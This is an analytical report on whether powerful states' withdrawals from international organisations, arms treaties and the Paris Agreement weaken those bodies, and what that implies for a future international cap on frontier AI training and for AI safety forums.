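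The data contain 100 withdrawals by powerful states, and none of the organisations died in the following year. If these withdrawals had no effect on survival, there would still be a roughly even chance of seeing no deaths. So the result is decent evidence that a powerful state's exit is not usually followed by a quick collapse, but it doesn't show that such exits help organisations survive.

Over a longer period, 51 organisations lost a powerful member, and five of them (about 10%) eventually died, compared with 26% of all organisations. This comparison makes exits look less harmful than they are. An organisation has to last long enough for a powerful state to join, become dissatisfied and leave, so those that died young are left out of the 51.

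Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas offer plausible reasons why an organisation might become stronger after a member leaves. The United States announced its exit from the UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) in 1995, taking away a quarter of its budget. UNIDO cut staff and restructured, and Britain and Germany decided to stay because of the reforms. Denmark and Switzerland pledged extra money.

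The two findings lead to opposite predictions for a leading AI state such as the United States, which founded many of the organisations it belongs to and is powerful in nearly all of them. The models test founders and powerful states separately, so they don't give an estimate for a state that is both. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas count 12 organisations that the United States left between 1919 and 2011, none of which died. But they also describe the case of the International Tin Council. The United States and Brazil, which they class as founders, declined to sign a renewed agreement in 1982, and the council died in 1990, after new technology and outside producers had pushed down the price of tin. It seems fair to assume, tentatively, that an American exit would not by itself kill an established organisation.

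### Threats, returns and copycats

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) extend their earlier count in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, a policy brief published in March. They report 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year, and find no increase in recent years. Withdrawals may seem to be rising because threats to withdraw also make the news, though states carry out only about 10% of them.

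One explanation treats withdrawal as a form of bargaining. A government that can't get its way through votes, money or diplomacy threatens to leave, and it leaves if the threat fails. Governments are more likely to do this when their preferences have diverged from other members', or when their power is declining and they expect a worse deal later. In 2018 the United States threatened to leave the Universal Postal Union, won lower costs, and dropped the threat before the waiting period ended.

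An estimate that counts only completed exits misses part of the damage. If members of an AI agreement weakened its testing rules to keep the United States in, safety would fall without any withdrawal. Bargaining can keep a state in only if the other members have something to offer it. They could change who pays for a testing programme or which models it covers, but they would struggle to satisfy a government that objects to international AI governance in principle.

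States often rejoin organisations they have left. The 2024 study gives a return rate of 40%, while the 2026 brief puts it at about half in some places and over half in another. The two cover different periods. Earlier leavers had more time to return before the later count, which would raise the brief's rate, but the brief also includes recent leavers that have had little time to return, which would lower it. The sources roughly agree on economically powerful states, for which the 2024 study found returns in 53 of 108 cases (49%). The United States rejoined six of the 12 organisations in its list, after gaps of five to 52 years, which are very long compared with the pace of AI progress (discussed below).

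States that rejoin an organization sometimes leave again. The United States announced in 1983 that it was leaving UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, and rejoined in 2003. It left again in 2018, rejoined in 2023, and in 2025 announced a third departure, which takes effect on 31 December 2026.

The 2024 study also finds that organisations do better when the state that left returns and somewhat worse when it doesn't, though the second result is only borderline significant. Part of this pattern is unavoidable, since no state can rejoin an organisation that no longer exists.

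In 2019, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that contagion was one of the main factors behind withdrawals, but in their 2026 brief they write that the vast majority of exits are one-offs. Both can be true, because one exit can raise the chance of another even if another rarely follows.

Suppose each member of a 50-state organisation has a 0.1% chance of leaving in a normal year, and one exit triples that chance for the other 49. The probability that at least one of them leaves within a year rises from about 5% to 14%. Even with contagion this strong, about 86% of exits would not be followed by another within a year.

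The brief adds an exception that matters for AI. Other members are more likely to follow when a politically or economically powerful state leaves. UNIDO is again the example. Britain, which had stayed after the American exit, withdrew in 2012. Lithuania left the same year, and New Zealand, France, Portugal, Belgium, Denmark, Greece and Slovakia had followed by 2017. UNIDO is therefore the best example of members banding together after a powerful state leaves, but it also shows that members may follow such a state out, and Denmark is named in both cases.

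Even a cluster of exits like this may have a common cause. When the International Whaling Commission agreed to ban commercial whaling in 1982, Canada and other countries left because they disliked the ban, not because another state had left first. Axis powers left organisations in the late 1930s, and Eastern European governments did so around 1950, for reasons that had little to do with any one organisation. If several members left AI agreements after an American exit, the indirect effect should include only those that left because the United States did. It would be hard to distinguish them from members that had reacted to the same commercial and military pressures.

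### The cost to the leaver's later agreements

An exit can also do damage outside the organisation. Schmidt (2023), in *Damaged Relations*, tested whether states become less willing to make treaties with a country that has left a treaty with them. The data cover 2,579 multilateral treaties registered with the UN between 1945 and 2010 and include 572 unilateral exits, in which one state left and the others stayed bound. Schmidt focused on the 222 exits that were the first from their treaty, so that later exits would not confound the results.

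Schmidt used a method called difference-in-differences to compare the states still in the treaty after each exit with similar states that had never belonged to it. Schmidt matched the two groups on trade with the leaver, military and economic capabilities, level of democracy and past treaty-making. The study then counted, before and after the exit, how many treaties each group joined that the leaver already belonged to. If the leaver's reputation suffered everywhere, both groups should join fewer of these treaties after the exit, but if only the remaining members cared, the drop should be limited to them.

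Over the seven years from the exit, remaining members joined 7.9% fewer treaties with the leaver than the comparison group did, while non-members barely changed their behaviour. Schmidt illustrates this with an average treaty, which has about 25 members. Those members would normally ratify 368 treaties with the leaver over seven years, but after an exit they ratify 339, or 29 fewer.

The timing suggests that the exit itself caused some of the decline in cooperation. If the government's hostility explained the whole decline, cooperation should have started falling before the exit, and in the main analysis it didn't. Still, the design can't rule out every hidden difference between members and non-members.

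The effect is larger when a major power leaves, when the treaty has at least 20 members, and when the treaty is the charter of an international organisation. Exits from security or economic treaties also reduce cooperation on other subjects, much more than exits from human rights or environmental treaties do. An American exit from a binding AI treaty would meet most of these conditions, so 8% may be too low for it.

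Even a loss twice that size would still leave most cooperation in place. Schmidt's measure also gives every treaty equal weight, so losing one important AI agreement would count no more than losing a minor fisheries deal. The damage can be temporary. France's withdrawal in 1966 from NATO's agreement on the status of troops angered its allies, who ratified fewer treaties with it for several years. Their ratifications returned to the old level by 1972, two years after President de Gaulle's death.

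Other penalties are unlikely to deter a leading AI state. *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas 2025) finds that states that leave international organisations look riskier to investors and are less likely to be elected to a temporary seat on the UN Security Council. The loss of election chances would not affect the United States or China, which hold permanent seats. The material costs of leaving economic organisations are limited on average.

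### Alive but not necessarily useful

All the survival figures count an organisation as either surviving or defunct. Under the ten-year rule, an organisation that met once and then did nothing for nine years would count as a survivor. Political scientists call organisations that exist mostly in name "zombies". Eilstrup-Sangiovanni cites the Arab Maghreb Union, a North African group that stopped meeting in 1994 and resumed in 2012. An AI safety body that was dormant for even two years would miss several generations of models.

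Japan announced in 2018 that it was leaving the International Whaling Commission. The commission survived, and its remaining members agree with one another more than before, but Japan is no longer bound by the ban on commercial whaling, the rule it had objected to. The commission's survival is therefore a poor measure of what happened to whales. Similarly, an agreement capping AI training could keep its secretariat, its meetings and most of its members after an American exit while the largest training runs went ahead outside it.

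GDP is an incomplete measure of a state's power in an organization because it doesn't show how much of the regulated activity the state would take with it if it left. Australia mined about 30% of the world's bauxite, the ore used to make aluminium, when it announced in 1991 that it would leave the International Bauxite Association. Other members left too, money ran short, and the association dissolved within a few years. Coffee is a partial counterexample. In 1986 observers had little doubt that the International Coffee Organization could not function effectively without the United States, its largest customer, which bought a quarter of the world's coffee imports. The United States left in 1993, and the organization still existed when the country rejoined in 2005, though its survival doesn't show that it functioned effectively in between.

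The American share of AI compute is more than twice Australia's share of bauxite. The survival rate of organisations is therefore very weak evidence of the direct effect of an exit from a cap. It is better evidence of the indirect effect, because members that keep an organisation running are at least able to keep their own commitments.

### From treaty organisations to AI forums

The 2024 study would have excluded both the International AI Safety Report and the network of testing institutes, since neither is a treaty-based organisation with its own permanent secretariat. This probably makes them more fragile than the survival figures suggest. According to Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, scholars expect formal organisations to last because they are expensive to set up, so members prefer to repair them, and because their officials will look for new work for them before accepting closure. A voluntary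 forum has much less of this protection and can end without any announcement if nobody offers to host the next meeting.

Governments may also find informal bodies easier to leave. In January 2026 the United States announced it would withdraw from 66 international bodies. According to the 2026 brief, only a handful of these were among the roughly 90 formal organisations it belongs to. Most of the non-UN bodies were forums, coalitions, funds and programmes, which look more like today's AI arrangements than the WTO does. Schmidt's results don't cover informal agreements either, so nobody knows whether stepping back from a declaration damages later cooperation the way leaving a treaty does.

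The main AI safety forums are also vulnerable because they are all less than ten years old. In Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's own dataset, which uses a broader definition of death that includes mergers and replacements, 218 of the 561 organisations had died by 2015. Their average age at death was 23, and 22% of the deaths came within ten years of founding. Most members of a forum that young are founders, so most possible exits would be by founders, the only kind of exit that seems to raise the risk of death.

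Informality has some advantages. The Safety Report needed no treaty amendment or replacement budget vote to continue without American backing, and a government can rejoin such a project without asking its parliament. The type of work also matters. In the 2024 study, technical and scientific organisations had about half the death risk of economic ones, while security organisations had roughly 1.8 times the risk, though the evidence for the security figure is weaker. A permanent scientific panel on AI would belong to the technical and scientific group, while a treaty that limited training runs for fear of a rival's AI would have more in common with the security organisations.

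## Do rivals respond in kind? Exits from arms treaties

A cap on frontier AI would have more in common with an arms treaty than with most of the organisations in the withdrawal data. Two states would largely decide whether it worked, each would give up a possible lead over the other, and neither would trust the other's claim to be complying. Scher and colleagues expect so little trust that their draft supports separate American and Chinese efforts to verify compliance. Finke sees a close parallel in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, because it limited future technology as well as existing weapons.

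Arms treaties also give better evidence of how rivals respond to an exit, because outsiders can often see whether a rival builds the weapons the treaty ruled out. In the cases below, rivals usually responded formally soon after the exit but took a year or more to change what they built or deployed. Some of those changes would probably have happened without the exit.

### Missile defence and START II

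The ABM Treaty strictly limited the defences that the United States and the Soviet Union could build against each other's long-range missiles. President George W. Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001, and the United States left on 13 June 2002. Bush cited the threat from terrorists and "rogue states", not Russia. The Acronym Institute's *US Withdrawal from ABM Treaty/Russia Withdrawal from START II* (2002) reprints an article by Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, who was fully confident that leaving would not cause an arms race with Russia.

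On 14 June, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, a 1993 treaty that would have limited each side to 3,500 deployed warheads. The United States lost little as a result, although the declaration looks like immediate retaliation. START II had never taken effect, and two years earlier Russia had tied it to the survival of the ABM Treaty (Boese 2002, *Russia Declares Itself No Longer Bound by START II*). Three weeks before the United States left the ABM Treaty, the two presidents had also signed a replacement for START II that lowered the limit to 2,200 warheads. The main loss was START II's ban on putting several warheads on one land-based long-range missile, which the replacement left out.

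Russia's defence minister denied retaliating and told reporters that the American defence system existed "in virtual space, not in reality", according to Bellona (2002). Arms Control Today suggests that Russia reacted mildly in part because it didn't expect the United States to deploy a national system soon.

The military response became public almost 16 years later, on 1 March 2018, when President Putin presented a set of new nuclear weapons, including a heavy missile with multiple warheads, an undersea drone and a nuclear-powered cruise missile (*New Russian Weapons Raise Arms Race Fears*, Arms Control Today). Putin called this work Russia's answer to the American withdrawal (*Russia makes rapid headway in making new strategic weapons*, TASS). That counts against Wolfowitz's forecast, but Putin spoke less than three weeks before an election and had good reason to blame Washington. Russia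 would presumably have replaced some of its ageing missiles anyway.

### A violation before the exit

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Russian ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The United States gave notice on 2 February 2019 and left on 2 August. *Statement From Secretary of Defense Mark T. Esper on the INF Treaty* (2019) cites Russia's repeated violations as the cause. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty* (2019) adds that President Trump had complained that China, which never joined, was free to build such missiles.

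In 2014 the United States had first accused Russia of developing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729. Some NATO members doubted the evidence for years, and several allies urged caution when Trump announced the exit. Chancellor Merkel and other European leaders won a 60-day delay for more talks with Russia. In December 2018 NATO's foreign ministers formally backed the American finding.

After receiving the American notice, Putin suspended Russia's participation and said it would develop new missiles. But he promised not to deploy them in any region until the United States deployed its own there. NATO members rejected the offer because Russia had already deployed the 9M729.

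Russia ended this moratorium on 4 August 2025, six years after the American exit. Liang (2025), in *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*, reports that Russia cited American deployments of the new Typhon launcher, which the US Army had taken to the Philippines in 2024 and to Australia in July 2025. The moratorium can't have meant much in Europe even before then, because Russia had fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at Ukraine in November 2024.

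### Open Skies

The Treaty on Open Skies let its 34 members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. The United States gave notice on 22 May 2020 and left on 22 November. It complained that Russia had restricted flights over Moscow, the Kaliningrad region and the border with two breakaway parts of Georgia, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* (2021). The European Leadership Network's *ELN brief on the US withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty* (2020) quotes a statement in which Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said that the United States might reconsider if Russia complied fully.

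The American exit made membership worse for Russia. Russian aircraft could no longer fly over the United States, while America's allies could still fly over Russia and might pass on what they saw. Graef, in *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies*, traces what happened next:

- In November 2020, Russia demanded written guarantees that members would not share data with the United States and would allow flights over American bases in Europe.
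- On 22 December, it gave them until 1 January to accept in a legally binding form. Sixteen European members refused but offered to keep talking.
- On 15 January 2021, Russia began its domestic withdrawal procedures, while saying that it might still change course if the United States returned.
- On 27 May, the Biden administration told Russia that it would not rejoin. Russia gave formal notice on 18 June and left on 18 December.

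The other 32 members stayed, but the treaty was much less useful to them. Almost a third of all flights had gone over Russia and Belarus, and Canada had flown more than half of its missions there. NATO members don't inspect one another, so they had few places left to observe. At the end of 2021 they still hadn't agreed on how to divide the next year's flights.

*Foreign Ministry statement on the withdrawal of the Russian Federation* (2021) claims that the two exits reduced the covered area by about 80%. That looks too high, since Canada, which is about as large as the United States, stayed. The loss was nearer 60% by land area.

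### Iran's delayed response

The 2015 Iran nuclear deal gave Iran relief from sanctions in exchange for limits on its nuclear programme. President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, arguing that the limits expired too soon and that the deal ignored Iran's missiles and its conduct in the region. China, Russia, Britain, France and Germany stayed in the deal, but they could not replace the trade that American sanctions deterred, so Iran lost much of what it had been promised.

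Iran kept its uranium enrichment within the limits for over a year before the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, recorded two breaches. On 1 July 2019, Iran's stockpile was 205 kg, just over the limit (IAEA, 2019). A week later, inspectors confirmed that Iran was enriching uranium beyond the permitted 3.67% (IAEA, *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran*, 2019). The Iran Primer judged these early breaches reversible and too small to make much difference to how quickly Iran could produce material for a bomb.

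Iran's later steps were far more serious. In February 2021, it stopped applying an agreement that gave inspectors wider access, so they could no longer enter the workshops that make enrichment equipment. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that by 13 June 2025 Iran had 9,875 kg of enriched uranium, about 48 times the stockpile of July 2019. This included 441 kg enriched up to 60%, which is a short technical step from weapons grade and could be enough for ten bombs, according to PBS's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*.

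Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day, and the United States joined on 22 June. Inspectors had still not returned to any of the sites bombed that month as of November 2026, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

The American exit very probably caused Iran's first breaches, because Iran lost its main reason to comply and escalated in small steps that it could reverse if the sanctions ended. The later steps had more mixed causes. For example, Iran cut back inspections three months after its leading nuclear scientist was assassinated. Iran exceeded the limits openly while staying in the deal, so a count of withdrawals would show no response.

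### North Korea and the landmine ban

North Korea announced in 1993 that it was leaving the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but reversed the decision before it took effect. It left in 2003, citing hostile American policy and an IAEA resolution, and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Many treaty members, including the United States, don't recognise the withdrawal as valid.

South Korea and Japan, which had the most to fear, stayed in the treaty and did not acquire nuclear weapons. Finke finds that no other member has ever used the withdrawal clause. This is the best evidence here that a dangerous exit need not lead others to leave, but the United States had promised to protect both neighbours. A country that kept to an AI cap while its rival exceeded it might have no such protector.

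In 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice that they would leave the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. They all cited the military threat from Russia, which had never joined the treaty. More than 150 members stayed, although Ukraine said it was suspending its obligations while it fought Russia's invasion.

| Exit | Stated reason | The rival's response | Other members |
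|---|---|---|---|
| United States, ABM Treaty, June 2002 | Missile threats from "rogue states" | Russia dropped START II the next day and presented new weapons in 2018 | None that mattered |
| North Korea, Non-Proliferation Treaty, 2003 | US hostility and an IAEA resolution | South Korea and Japan stayed | No other state has left |
| United States, Iran deal, May 2018 | Limits too short and too narrow | Iran exceeded the limits from July 2019 and cut inspections in February 2021 | Five other powers stayed |
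| United States, INF Treaty, August 2019 | Russian violations | Russia suspended the treaty on receiving notice and ended its moratorium in August 2025 | None that mattered |
| United States, Open Skies, November 2020 | Russian limits on flights | Russia left in December 2021 | 32 stayed |
| Five neighbours of Russia, landmine ban, notice in 2025 | Threat from Russia | Russia had never joined | More than 150 stayed |

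### Treaties between two rivals and treaties among many

The ABM and INF treaties were in practice agreements between Washington and Moscow, so an exit by either ended them. Russia's formal suspension of the INF Treaty is therefore little evidence of contagion. The better test in such cases is whether the rival then does what the treaty had banned. Russia did so gradually, and the two countries kept making agreements for years. In 2010 they signed New START, which limited nuclear weapons. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, alleging American non-compliance, and the treaty has since expired.

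In the larger treaties, nearly all the other members stayed. Only one of the 33 remaining members of Open Skies (3%) followed the United States out, but it had about half of their combined territory.

The same problem would arise with AI. If China followed the United States out of a cap and 30 middle powers stayed, 97% of the members left after the US exit would have kept their commitments, but the cap would cover almost no frontier developers. A contagion estimate therefore has to weight each state by its AI capability.

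### How much of the response the exit caused

Every American exit in the table was followed by some hostile step from the other side. Several of these steps had been under way before the exit or had other causes, so the table doesn't show that rivals nearly always retaliate.

In the INF case, someone who treated Russia's whole force of 9M729 missiles as a response to the American exit would count up to five battalions, when at most one came afterwards. Press reports in 2019 put the force at four battalions, and Liang cites later open-source analysis suggesting there may now be a fifth. It is harder to tell whether the Oreshnik was a response to the exit, because Russia was fighting a major war when it first used the missile. According to Esper's statement, the Pentagon had also begun research on ground-launched missiles before the exit, in 2017, within the treaty's rules.

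The Open Skies Treaty is the strongest case of one exit prompting another. Russia's demands followed directly from the American exit, and it waited to give formal notice until the United States had refused to return. Some doubt remains because Russia gave the other members ten days over the Christmas holidays to accept its terms, even though they had planned a meeting on the subject for 25 January. A government that badly wanted to stay would probably have waited for the meeting.

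The exits from the landmine treaty are probably the weakest evidence of contagion, even though they look the most like it. Five neighbours left within months of one another, but all five were reacting to Russia's war on Ukraine. The defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states jointly recommended leaving, so none of the four was simply following another. Contagion could still have added to this common cause, because acting together may have made the decision politically easier and Finland announced its plan two weeks later, but we can't tell how much it added from the order of the exits.

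The rival's response must also be compared with what it would have done had the other state stayed. Suppose a rival has an 80% chance of abandoning its restraint within five years of an exit, and would have had a 40% chance without the exit. The exit then adds 40 percentage points, and half of the times the rival abandons its restraint after an exit, it would have done so anyway.

The cases are also too few and too closely related to give a reliable rate. Three of the six concern the United States and Russia, whose relations were deteriorating for many reasons, so they are closer to one case than to three independent ones. Exits with dramatic consequences are also easier to remember, which probably makes any list like this one too alarming. On this evidence, it seems reasonable to expect that after an exit a main rival's restraint will weaken and most other members will stay, but the cases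 don't support a precise probability for either.

### From missiles to AI models

Russia's mild reaction in 2002, when American missile defences barely existed, suggests that rivals respond more to what the leaving state can do than to the exit itself. When the United States left the INF Treaty, it had no banned missiles ready to deploy. The Congressional Research Service expected new ballistic missiles to take at least five years, so Russia could wait before responding.

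Rivals held back for one to six years in the Iran and INF cases, but China would have much less time to respond if the United States left an AI cap. American companies already have the data centres, so they could start a larger training run almost immediately. The earlier delays are therefore a poor guide to how long a rival would hold back in AI.

Private developers also make restraint harder after an exit. Arms manufacturers build missiles when a government orders them, so a government can leave a missile treaty and still choose not to deploy any. Putin's conditional pledge relied on that control. AI companies can build systems without a government order, so a government that left a cap but still wanted to show restraint toward its rival would need domestic rules to limit them.

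AI capability is also much harder to count than warheads or uranium. While it had access, the IAEA could report Iran's uranium stockpile to a tenth of a kilogram. Inspectors could count chips similarly, but better algorithms let developers get more capability from the same chips. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict some AI research as well, and to check compliance partly through interviews and whistleblowers. Such evidence would be easier to dispute than a measured stockpile.

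Verification was difficult even for missiles. In January 2019, Russia offered to display its 9M729 missile and demonstrate that it could not fly far enough to break the INF Treaty. American officials refused, partly because an inspection would not show how far the missile could travel. Similarly, a visit to a data centre might not show what a model trained there can do. The United States cited Russian violations in two of its four treaty exits, so an AI agreement with weak verification could give a state that wants to leave a reason to cite, whether or not its rival has cheated.

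Finke would leave out a withdrawal clause if every state capable of frontier development had joined, partly because of the disputes over the US exit from the ABM Treaty and North Korea's exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Leaving out the clause could make it harder for a state to leave openly. But Iran abandoned its limits under the 2015 nuclear deal without withdrawing from it, and a leading AI state could do the same with an AI treaty.

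## How large are the knock-on losses? Studies of the US exit from the Paris Agreement

The United States has left the Paris climate agreement twice, and researchers have studied the consequences more closely than those of any other exit by a major state. Under the 2015 agreement, each country chooses its own target for cutting greenhouse gas emissions and submits a new one every five years. Countries must prepare and report these targets but have no legal duty to meet them.

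President Trump announced the first US exit from the Paris Agreement in June 2017. It took effect in November 2020, and President Biden rejoined about three and a half months later. The second exit took effect on 27 January 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026). Emissions are easier to add up than missiles or safety tests, so researchers can estimate how much of the world's planned effort was lost when the United States left, and then check whether other countries did less.

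### The lost pledge and the leakage

*The Consequences of Unilateral Withdrawals from the Paris Agreement* (Larch and Wanner, 2022) uses a model of world trade to simulate 140 exits, one for each country or region in its data. In each run, the countries that stay charge a carbon tax just high enough to meet their pledges, and the one that leaves charges none. In the model, world carbon emissions are 25.4% lower than under business as usual if everyone keeps their pledges, but only 17.3% lower without the American pledge. The US exit therefore directly removes 31.8% of the world's planned reduction.

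The exit also causes carbon leakage, which happens when climate policy in some countries raises emissions in others. Some energy-intensive production moves to the country without a carbon tax. That country also burns more coal, oil and gas because lower demand elsewhere pushes down world fuel prices. When the US leaves, leakage raises its emissions 9.5% above business as usual and removes another 6.4% of the world's planned emissions cut.

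| | United States leaves | China leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon emissions in 2014 (million tonnes) | 5,156 | 7,998 |
| Pledged cut below business as usual | 47% | 11.3% |
| Share of the world cut lost directly | 31.8% | 11.9% |
| Rise in the leaver's emissions above business as usual | 9.5% | 11.6% |
| Share of the world cut lost through leakage | 6.4% | 12.2% |
| Total share lost | 38.2% | 24.1% |

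China's exit would cause a smaller direct loss than an American exit, but more leakage. The direct loss is a country's emissions multiplied by the depth of its pledge, or about 2,400 million tonnes for the United States and 900 million for China. Leakage depends on how much the leaver emits and how much everyone else is still cutting. China emits more, and because its pledge is mild, its exit would leave 88% of the world's planned cuts in place, compared with 68% after an American exit. Fuel prices would therefore fall further if China left. India's exit would remove nothing directly, because its pledge required no cut below business as usual, but leakage would still eliminate 4% of the world's reduction.

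Nearly all of this leakage comes through fuel prices, so its size depends on how much fuel producers cut output when prices fall. If they cut it readily, prices fall less and the leaver has less reason to burn more fuel. When Larch and Wanner varied this assumption, the total loss ranged from 34.6% to 43.6% for an American exit and from 17.2% to 33.7% for a Chinese exit. Their model also tends to produce more leakage than others. In a standard test where only the richer countries cut emissions, its leakage rate was 25.6%, compared with 5% to 19% in one group of comparable models.

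Larch and Wanner's leakage consists of extra emissions from the country that left. They assume that every other country still meets its pledge in full, so their 38.2% is an estimate of the loss from an American exit without contagion, meaning that no other government changes its target.

The estimate also assumes that the United States would otherwise have kept its promise, which was doubtful even before 2017. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) publishes a yearly comparison of pledges and expected emissions that helps to correct for this. Tandon and Keating (2025), in *UNEP*, report that full implementation of all pledges would have cut world emissions by 12% to 15% between 2019 and 2035, or by 9% to 11% without the American pledge. The cut is about a quarter smaller without that pledge, which is reasonably close to Larch and Wanner's direct share given the different baseline and newer pledges.

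But the same UNEP figures suggest that much of this loss consists of cuts that were not expected to happen anyway. Dropping the American pledge adds about 2 billion tonnes to the gap between promised emissions in 2030 and the level needed for the Paris temperature goals. Over one year, the forecast for American emissions in 2030 rose by only about 1 billion tonnes, mainly because the government reversed its climate policies. So roughly half of the 2 billion tonnes was not expected to be cut under the earlier policies either. The other half reflects the policy reversals, most of which a hostile government could have made without leaving the agreement.

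### When countries respond to one another

*How US withdrawal might influence cooperation under the Paris climate agreement* (Sælen, Hovi and colleagues, 2020) lets other countries' pledges change, whereas Larch and Wanner hold them fixed. In its model, 162 actors, counting the EU as one, set new pledges every five years.

Each pledge has two parts. The first is the cut a country would make whatever others did, which the model takes from the country's first Paris pledge. The second is its response to other countries. The country averages what others are promising and what they have recently delivered, giving more weight to large emitters and less to claims it doesn't trust. It then multiplies the result by a reciprocity parameter between 0 and 1, where 0 means it ignores other countries. At 0.5, a country that sees others cut one percentage point more will add half a point to its own cut.

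Sælen and colleagues compared three scenarios. In the first, the United States stays in the agreement. In the second, President Trump serves one term and American emissions cuts start four years late. In the third, he serves two terms in a row and they start ten years late. His successor immediately rejoins and returns to President Obama's level of ambition. The researchers ran the model with 1,054,152 combinations of scenario and settings, varying reciprocity, trust, compliance and how much countries raised their pledges in 2020. They counted the runs that stayed within a carbon budget for limiting warming to 2°C.

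| Share of runs within the looser 2°C budget | No exit | One term | Two terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries never lower their pledges | 0.64% | 0.33% | 0.12% |
| Countries may lower their pledges | 0.47% | 0.23% | 0.08% |

The percentages in the table are shares of settings, not probabilities, so the first row does not mean that a two-term exit cuts the chance of success by four-fifths. The settings are spaced evenly across each range, and they include worlds in which no country ever keeps a pledge. Nobody knows how likely each combination is, and a different choice of ranges would give different percentages. The table does show that an exit narrows the conditions for success. For example, the lowest average reciprocity in any successful run was 0.2 without an exit and 0.5 after a two-term exit.

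In a model run by Sælen and colleagues that sets reciprocity at 0.9, the US exit eventually reduces other countries' emissions cuts by more than it reduces American cuts. This takes about twenty years, partly because a pledge covers a period that begins about five years after a country submits it. At zero reciprocity, the exit has no effect on other countries. With every setting at its midpoint, the exit hardly changes world emissions, because the Paris process fails with or without the United States.

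A simpler calculation gives a sense of how much depends on this one number. Take a leaving state with 15% of world emissions, and assume that every other country changes its own cuts by a fraction r of the change in the average cut. Each response then leads to further responses. Once these settle, other countries' loss for each unit of effort the leaver drops is:

q / (1 − q), where q = 0.85 × r

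| Reciprocity (r) | Change in others' effort for each unit the leaver drops |
|---|---|
| −0.4 | Gain of 0.25 |
| 0 | None |
| 0.2 | Loss of 0.2 |
| 0.5 | Loss of 0.7 |
| 0.9 | Loss of 3.3 |

The others' loss exceeds the leaver's only if r is above about 0.6. This version omits distrust and delay, which both weaken the response in the full model.

Sælen and colleagues describe the reciprocity parameter as unobservable, so they could not estimate it from data. They also left out negative values, reasoning that these would obviously miss the 2°C goal in their model. As a result, the simulation could never show other countries making up for the American loss, which many economic models of climate cooperation predict. The researchers defend a positive value mainly with laboratory experiments in which people contribute more when others do. Their model can show how a loss would spread if countries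 reciprocate, but it provides no evidence that they do.

### Evidence from surveys

Surveys can test reciprocity more directly, at least among the public. *Commitment-Failures Are Unlikely to Undermine Public Support for the Paris Agreement* (Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer, 2019) surveyed about 3,000 people in China and 3,000 in the United States. Respondents chose between pairs of possible climate agreements that differed in cost, membership, legal force and other features. Randomly chosen groups were also told how much coal their own country and others were burning.

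Learning that other countries were burning more coal did little to reduce support for an agreement. In one case, news of rising British coal use lowered support for the most popular agreement by 12 percentage points, but support stayed above 75%. Americans who learned that China was burning more coal became keener to include China in an agreement. Chinese respondents barely reacted to other countries' behaviour.

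This is decent evidence against a strong public backlash, but it concerns coal use, not a treaty exit. People may also want less coal for cleaner air at home, whatever other countries do. Most of the Chinese respondents misread the information about their own country's coal use, although excluding those who failed the comprehension checks did not change the results much.

Other researchers did find reciprocity. *Improving public support for climate action through multilateralism* reports experiments in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. People were especially likely to support a climate policy when households abroad would pay exactly as much as their own. When the costs differed, who paid more had little effect on support. On this evidence, an exit could reduce support by making the burden unequal, though one country's exit changes the average cost abroad by only a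 limited amount.

Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer (2022), in *Domestic provision of global public goods*, offer a way to reconcile these results. In their experiments in China and the United States, people became more willing to support action at home when they heard that other countries were cutting emissions. Whether they became less willing when another country's emissions rose depended on which country it was and on their own country's record.

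The model by Sælen and colleagues uses the same reciprocity parameter for good and bad news, so it may exaggerate how much an exit discourages others. But an exit can reduce effort elsewhere even if nobody reacts to the exit itself, because if the United States had stayed and cut its emissions, its example might have increased support for cuts in other countries.

The political scientists Sabrina Arias and Lotem Bassan-Nygate ran the most relevant experiments, which they summarise in *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?* (Good Authority, 2026). In Argentina, they told some people about the American exit and others that Argentina itself might leave. News of the American exit slightly weakened concern about climate change but had no meaningful effect on support for the Paris Agreement. The prospect of Argentina leaving reduced that support.

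The same pattern appeared in the United States, where Republican support for the agreement was 9.3 percentage points lower in the weeks after President Trump announced the second exit than before. This is a before-and-after comparison, so other events in those weeks could have contributed. But the drop is consistent with earlier survey experiments in *International Commitments and Domestic Opinion* (Tingley 2019), in which Americans supported emission controls much more in scenarios where their government had joined Paris. An exit seems to change opinion mainly in the country that leaves, which could prolong the direct loss by making it harder for a later government to return.

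The surveys fit weak reciprocity better than the value of 0.9 that produced the twenty-year result. They are weaker evidence about governments, which also listen to industries that compete with American firms and may care much more about unequal costs than voters do.

### What other countries did

In 2017 many observers feared a domino effect. According to Sælen and colleagues, other researchers had named Turkey, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia as likely to follow the United States out. *Disapproval of Climate Policy Dismantlement* (Kenny, 2023) cites a model in which the chance of staying below 2°C fell from about two-thirds to 10% when the rest of the world copied an eight-year American delay.

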